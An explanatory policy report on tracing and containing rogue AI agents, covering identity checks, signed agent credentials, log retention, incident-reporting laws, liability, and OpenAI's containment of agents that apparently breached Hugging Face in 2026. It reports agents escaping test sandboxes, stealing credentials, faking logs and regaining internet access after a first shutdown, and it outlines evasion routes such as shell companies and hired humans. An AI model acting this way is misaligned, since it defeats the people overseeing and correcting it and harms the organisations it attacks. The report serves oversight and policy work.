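A cloud company can check its customers much as a bank does, by asking for identity documents, finding out who really owns a company that wants an account, and confirming that the payment comes from the same customer. If investigators later trace an attack to a rented machine, the account should lead to a real person.

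In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. Without such a rule, each company chooses how strictly to check its customers' identities.

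The proposed reports would have revealed little about a rogue AI, because it needs chips to run a model that has already been trained. Identity checks are more relevant, but an agent could get around a rule for foreign customers by renting through an American shell company. It could also use a reseller that rents chips from a large cloud company and does not check its own customers.

A spending threshold would exempt students and small businesses, but it could also exempt a rogue AI. A server with eight H100 chips, enough to run a large open-weight model, costs about $11,500 a month, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. A rule that applied only above $100,000 a month would miss that server, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many ordinary start-ups and university laboratories.

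### Identifiers and signed credentials

A cloud account identifies whoever rents the machine an agent runs on, but the websites the agent visits have no access to that account. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that the company deploying an agent would attach an identifier to the agent's outputs. A unique identifier could link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

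*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, applies the idea to individual instances, such as a single chat session with Claude. It compares an instance's identifier to an aircraft's, which picks out a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about all other 747s. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an AI could have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people.

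An identifier that is only a name is easy to fake. Anyone could have called an account "OpenAIResearcher", as agents did on the German wiki. A signed credential is much harder to forge:

1. An issuer, such as the company that runs the agent, establishes who is responsible for it. It then issues a credential containing a public key, a long number that anyone may see.
2. The agent's software keeps a matching private key and uses it to sign each request mathematically.
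3. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the credential really came from the issuer.
4. The website confirms that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not cancelled it.

Somebody who copies the credential but not the private key cannot produce valid signatures.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that an agent's credential include its owner or deployer, its creation and expiry dates, and a hash (a short identifying code) of its model's weights. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains, agents from the same release share this hash, so it is only class evidence. Even slight fine-tuning would change the hash, and a website cannot easily confirm that an agent is running the model listed in its credential.

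*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If a website recorded an agent's global identifier, the organisation behind the agent could match it to a local one and find the session, without the website needing to know the customer's name.

Some of these measures are already in use. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 on signed requests from automated visitors, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests that year. These signatures show which company runs the agent, but do not by themselves identify the customer or the instance.

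Even this limited information would have told the German wiki's moderators whom to contact in June. OpenAI had given the agents on the wiki permission to use the web, so it could have signed their requests. Signing would probably not have helped Hugging Face or PyPI, because the developers did not expect the agents in those cases to reach the internet and had no reason to give them credentials.

### What would a missing credential show?

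If nearly all legitimate AI agents carried identifiers, a missing one could serve as a warning, so the system could help even if a rogue AI carried none. Similarly, a thief can take the plates off a car, but police will notice because nearly every other car has them.

"Nearly all" has to be very close to all. Suppose that a service used only by agents receives a million visits a day, and that 100 of them come from rogue agents without credentials. If 95% of the legitimate visits carry a credential, about 50,000 do not, and a visit without one has only a 0.2% chance of being rogue. If 99.99% carry one, the chance rises to about 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

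Most websites also have human visitors, who carry no agent credential, so a rogue agent that passes for a person would not stand out for lacking one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) therefore suggests that services could require identifiers where they expect only agents, such as in a channel built for automated transactions. Elsewhere, a website would have to detect agents by their behaviour, which is unreliable, or require people too to prove who they are.

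A rogue AI could also steal a credential. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, and Claude used a security company's credentials. A stolen agent credential would point investigators to the victim of the theft, just as the network address in Lin's example pointed to Karen. But the issuer could cancel the credential, an early expiry date would limit how long the AI could use it, and the victim's records might show how the AI got it.

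An AI could also hire or deceive a person to get past identity checks. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and a worker on the website TaskRabbit solved a "prove you are human" puzzle for it, though researchers handled some of the steps for the model. A person who opened an account for an agent could pass almost any identity check, but investigators would then have somebody to question.

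Credentials are therefore unlikely to stop a capable rogue AI that has money or helpers. They would work better against an agent with neither, and would be most useful for tracing legitimate agents that misbehave while still using their developer's normal connection.

### How long should developers keep logs?

Developers identified most of the 2026 agents from stored records, but an agent that can edit its own log could ruin this evidence. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their activity logs, though apparently not the copies that OpenAI's monitors read.

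The usual way to protect an agent's log is to have a separate system write it. Developers can also make tampering detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. If the developer regularly gives the latest hash to an outside body, even the developer's own staff cannot rewrite the whole log undetected.

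Whether a case can be solved could depend on how long companies keep their records. Anthropic took about seven months to find Claude's January intrusion, and OpenAI took about two months to find the Australian Medicare access. A company that deleted its records after 30 days, as some AI companies have done with business customers' data, would have lost the evidence in both cases.

The European Union's AI Act requires the automatic logs of "high-risk" systems to be kept for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for the January intrusion. Whether a system is high-risk also depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants, so the requirement would not normally cover an internal hacking test.

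Keeping records for longer reduces users' privacy even when nothing goes wrong, because people tell AI systems about their health, their money and their employers' secrets. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Developers could protect privacy better by keeping records of their own tests for years and customers' conversations for much less time. Most of the known 2026 intrusions came from testing and training, so this policy would have preserved most of the useful evidence.

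But no retention rule for developers helps with a self-hosted rogue AI.

### What developers must report

Developers' records help outsiders only if the developer discloses what it finds. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the laws define the term identically. It covers four situations:

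- a catastrophe involving a model, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe

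AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives California's reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. New York allows 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its online portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

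A report can be very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the incident and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text on the legal database CounselStack. New York requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a victim trying to match its evidence with a developer's, as Hugging Face did, would learn nothing from them unless officials passed the information on.

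### Why the 2026 incidents fell below the threshold

The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena think it arguable that OpenAI's agents deceived their developer and that the test was not designed to elicit what they did. They think the last condition would be hardest to meet, since the attack was far removed from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A deputy director of California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Claude package incident would probably have fallen outside the law too, since it injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal it.

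New York nearly had a broader law. An earlier version of its bill, summarised by the law firm Willkie (2025), also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the text with language almost identical to California's. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. In a post quoted in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), he wrote that the earlier version would have made OpenAI disclose the attack.

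Supporters of a high reporting threshold do not want officials to spend time on minor faults. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An analysis for the California State Assembly described the law as "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that regulating too early may entrench ineffective rules. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, but want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

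Anthropic's search of its records suggests that a lower reporting threshold need not overwhelm officials. Reporting all 9.2 million transcripts its software flagged would have been useless, but a law requiring reports of confirmed break-ins would have produced only four from Anthropic. Such a law also would not have required anyone to judge whether a model had "deceived" its developer.

The threshold for stolen weights is harder to defend. Under this definition, a developer that discovers a theft doesn't have to report it until somebody is hurt, even though the thief could already be running the model without safeguards. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when there is no harm. For a self-hosted rogue AI, such a report might be the only early warning, and investigators would learn which model to look for.

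### Proposals since the attacks

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident, quoted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), covers conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition would have included the Hugging Face attack and the Claude package, but probably not the activity on the German wiki, which anyone could edit.

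New York legislators introduced a broader bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require developers to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours and have state-licensed examiners check their safety practices. It would also let the state limit the compute that developers use for training and automated research. It was still a proposal in early November.

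Reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay after discovery. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule could have cut OpenAI's four-week wait to three days, but it would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI noticed. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI also judged a separate incident, involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to meet its own criterion for disclosure. OpenAI may have been right, but under voluntary reporting the company under suspicion decides which incidents to report.

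### Privacy and anonymous speech

Agent identifiers could work like number plates, which do not publicly display the driver's name. The issuer would reveal the person behind an identifier only when a court ordered it. But the issuer would then hold a record linking people to everything their agents did, and a hostile government or a hacker might obtain it. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

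Identity checks would do much more harm if websites applied them to everyone because they could not tell agents from people. Whistleblowers, dissidents and people hiding from violent partners have good reasons not to give their names. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a law requiring identification for all online speech would probably face a similar challenge.

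South Korea tried something close to this from 2007, when it began requiring users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

Mandatory labels for AI can also raise free-speech problems. In November 2026 New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one of her concerns was that the bill would also have applied to artistic and expressive content. A rule that agents must identify themselves when they rent chips or move money would probably be easier to defend, because it would regulate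 transactions rather than speech.

Some protections don't require identifying anyone. Many programmers publish free software under a pseudonym, and PyPI would lose some of them if it required a passport. It could instead hold packages from new accounts for a day while its security software checks them. That delay would probably have kept Claude's package off all 15 systems that installed it.

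## What can enforcement do to a rogue AI once it is found?

Responders who find a rogue AI need separate steps to stop what it is doing, take away its tools and prevent it from acting again, and they have to repeat those steps for every running copy. With a burglar, police can do all three by detaining one person.

### What replaces an arrest

Responders can stop the program, cancel the passwords and keys it uses, disconnect or seize its machine, and restrict access to its weights. None of these steps is enough alone if the AI has copies or accounts elsewhere.

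| Step | What it stops | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | The running instance | The weights, and any program set to restart it |
| Revoking credentials | Access to accounts and servers | Credentials that responders don't know about |
| Disconnecting the machine | Attacks, commands and copying over the network | The instance itself, still running |
| Seizing the machine | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines |
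| Locking away the weights | New instances started from that file | Running instances, and other copies of the file |

Switching off a machine before copying its memory can destroy evidence, because some programs keep their records only in memory, as bandcampro's server did. Investigators may be able to copy the memory if they disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running, but an agent that detects the lost connection might delete its files.

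Responders also don't have to destroy the weights, because a stored model can do nothing until someone runs it. Keeping the weights lets researchers learn from the model later, as Anthropic did by rerunning Claude's intrusions.

### How OpenAI contained its agents

OpenAI's first attempt, in early July 2026, failed. Responders rebuilt Artifactory, the software server that agents had taken over, and blocked the known flaws. The tests then resumed with the same models, which kept looking for other routes to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were back online at 00:06 GMT on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw.

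On 19 July, the alert that led to the full investigation came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account. One agent finished its hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began.

OpenAI then used nearly all the steps in the table:

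- In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped six workloads that agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using as a message board.
- The same day, they blocked the test from starting again and cut the test machines off from the internet. They also began rebuilding the affected group of servers.
- By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
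- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down the related version that it had missed.

Deleting the accounts would not have been enough, because agents with the stolen signing key could make themselves administrators again. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment.

The missed version shows why locking away weights requires a complete inventory of saved versions. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and staff may be using any of them for small experiments. OpenAI later moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

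Stopping the models also did not clean up other companies' machines. Agents had installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Hugging Face had to remove the intruder on its own, and did so before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

This was an unusually favourable case, because OpenAI owned the machines and the weights and did not need a warrant. OpenAI has since set a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting dangerous behaviour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt every run of a particular test or agent across the company.

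### Does every copy have to be found?

Suppose that a rogue AI has 100 copies, and that investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others:

P(finding all 100) = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

They would miss five copies on average. They would need a 99.3% chance of finding each copy to have even a 50% chance of finding them all.

The chances of finding each copy are unlikely to be independent. If all 100 copies use one payment account, investigators who find the account may find every copy. If they had a 95% chance of finding the account, they would have about a 95% chance of finding all the copies. A shared mistake in how the copies connect to the internet could have the same effect.

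But some copies may be much harder to find than others. If 90 of 100 copies are certain to be found and the other ten each have a 50% chance, the average is still 95%, but the chance of finding all of them falls to about 0.1%. The remaining copies may also move or go silent when others disappear, which makes them harder to find. Investigators may do better to map the whole network quietly and act everywhere on the same day, although the AI can keep doing harm while they wait.

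A second search that was as good as the first and independent of it would raise the chance of finding all 100 copies from 0.6% to about 78%. But the copies that survive one search are often ones the same method would miss again, and they may multiply before the second search. If five survivors doubled in number every week, there would be 100 again in a little over four weeks.

Whether a few surviving copies of a rogue AI matter depends on what they can do. If police arrest 95 members of a gang of 100, the other five cannot clone themselves, and the gang will probably commit far fewer crimes. Five copies of an AI could rebuild the whole population, but only if they can get more chips and money. Without these, they might be no more than a nuisance. Even one copy would matter if it could carry out a catastrophic attack, or if it held the only stolen weights of a dangerous model and could publish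 them. If the weights are already public, deleting the last rogue copy would not stop somebody from starting another.

### Whom can prosecutors charge?

Prosecutors cannot put an AI on trial, so they must look for a responsible person or company. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, covers people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be able to show that the accused knew at the time why the access was not allowed.

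Legal accountability is difficult to establish when nobody ordered the attack. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker (2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*) that even if an AI agent acted intentionally, it would be hard to attribute its intention to the company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

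The law professor Paul Ohm sees a gap in the law here. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he said that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work to benefit the company. But an employee is a person and can have criminal intent, and nobody has tested whether an agent's reasoning could substitute for that intent.

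In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the authorities should not punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then changes and spreads. This approach would not cover any of the developers in the known 2026 cases, because their agents broke into other organisations during tests or training.

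Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, takes a broader view. He told Tucker that if an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The CFAA makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only for someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor using that offence would still have to show that somebody intended the access.

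Intent may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agents break into a computer could say it did not know they might. But this knowledge is probably better evidence of recklessness than of intent, because a company can know that an agent might break into something without knowing that it is breaking into a particular computer.

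Tucker reports that the FBI had not announced an investigation by 24 September. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by 13 October, although California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

### The civil case against OpenAI

A civil case can succeed on weaker proof than a criminal one, but someone has to bring it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that he did not plan to take legal action at that time.

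A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and is not asking for damages. LASST alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

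LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST also cites a state law, in effect since January 2026, that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

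The 2026 law removes one defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which raises much the same problem as the CFAA does. LASST must also show that it has the right to sue, because the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than LASST. LASST bases that right on having had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance.

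If LASST won, the order would probably make another intrusion easier to penalise, because a court could punish OpenAI for breaching it. No ruling had been reported by early December.

### Proposed changes to the law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, summarises the terms. The bill would amend the CFAA in three ways:

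- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
- Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Developers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so most could hardly deny knowing about those skills. A case would then depend mainly on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Critics could object that the bill would allow criminal punishment for carelessness, when American law usually allows that only for serious harm such as a death.

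The bill had not become law by early December. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of the Republican Party. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate draft bill from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Some experts told Johnson that the Federal Trade Commission could instead treat intrusions by agents as an unfair business practice and fine the companies.

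Australia has so far responded mainly with reviews and plans. After an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics website, the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, Information Age reported on 1 December. OpenAI also announced a taskforce to help prevent future attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

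The documents that Information Age describes also show how slowly a government can react to a warning. OpenAI's email arrived in a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. If an agent had still been active, it could have kept operating during those nine days.

### Would liability deter developers?

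A fine may not deter an AI, but penalties can deter a developer, which has money and offices to lose and executives who do not want to go to prison. Developers can also prevent many intrusions with little effort. The Claude incidents began with an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and a company facing a large penalty would have more reason to check for such mistakes.

The difficulty is that the threat of punishment works best when capture is likely, and in most of the known 2026 cases a developer or tester identified the agent from its own records. Suppose that the penalty for an intrusion is $100 million, and that outsiders would discover 20% of the intrusions a developer kept secret. A developer that reports an intrusion pays $100 million, while one that hides it pays $20 million on average. Reporting becomes the cheaper choice only if the penalty for a concealed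 intrusion exceeds $500 million, or the penalty for a reported one falls below $20 million. (These numbers are invented.)

A developer could also avoid searching its old records, or stop running the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. Liability would work better if developers also had a duty to keep and search records, and faced lower penalties when they reported promptly. Even then, a developer cannot pay more than it owns, so fines and damages do less to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

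### When the developer is unknown or the weights are public

If investigators cannot tell who built a rogue AI, they have no developer to punish. If the model is open-weight, they may know the developer but have little reason to blame it. Patel's statement suggests that the FBI would not pursue a company whose lawful model a criminal had altered. The Hawley–Murphy bill might apply to such a company if the company's safeguards were unreasonable, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Many leading open-weight developers are in China, where an American court could not easily enforce a judgment.

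Prosecutors could still charge whoever set the AI running, if there is such a person and they can be found. They could also pursue people who knowingly help the AI, such as someone who rents an office for its servers. A cloud company that unknowingly hosted the AI would usually close the account after a warning or a court order.

Governments can also act against property without convicting its owner. American courts can order the forfeiture of money or equipment used in a crime even when nobody has been charged. Freezing a rogue AI's funds could stop it from renting more chips. Police did something similar when they seized LockBit's servers. These measures can disrupt an AI but cannot deter people who release one anonymously, since they would lose only the equipment.

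### Who could act across borders?

Police normally need another country's consent to seize a computer there, and many governments apply the same rule to remote searches. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets member countries ask one another to preserve and hand over digital evidence quickly. It deals mostly with gathering evidence and gives no country a general right to delete programs on foreign machines. Russia and China have not joined.

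In the United States, a judge can authorise investigators to search a computer remotely when its user has hidden its location. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove intruders' code from hundreds of American computers, in many cases before the owners knew about it. An American warrant has no force abroad, but police forces can cooperate to carry out such an operation across borders. Also in 2021, police from several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and German police used them to send an update that uninstalled the malware. This worked because the infected machines took their instructions from central servers. Copies of an AI that each made their own decisions would not have to accept such an update.

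A government that shelters human hackers might still help against a rogue AI, because the AI could threaten its own systems too. But it might refuse if it suspected that the request was a pretext for spying, or if it wanted to study the AI. Schnader's proposal to let any state destroy an unattributed AI by cyber operations would remove the need to wait for consent. But a state could then damage a foreign hospital's server by mistake, or attack a rival's AI and falsely claim it was rogue.

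*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. Participants asked for faster analysis of attacks, infrastructure that could better withstand them and a detailed response plan written before a crisis.

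### RAND's study of last-resort options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options the United States could use quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how well this would work, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and fight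 back, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also very hard. The United States could try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Stored copies would probably keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could instead disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it all. The shutdown would also harm hospitals, banks and emergency services, and the AI would still be running on machines that people would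 have to find without the internet.

Vermeer thinks using other AI systems against a rogue AI is relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One kind would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete its copies. The defenders would have whole data centres available, while the rogue AI might struggle to get enough chips. But a program capable of defeating a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

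Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries in advance. The study deliberately left out local measures, so its conclusion does not apply to every rogue AI. Vermeer notes that if investigators know which data centre an AI is using, the authorities could cut the power to that site or region, which would do far less damage than a nuclear pulse.
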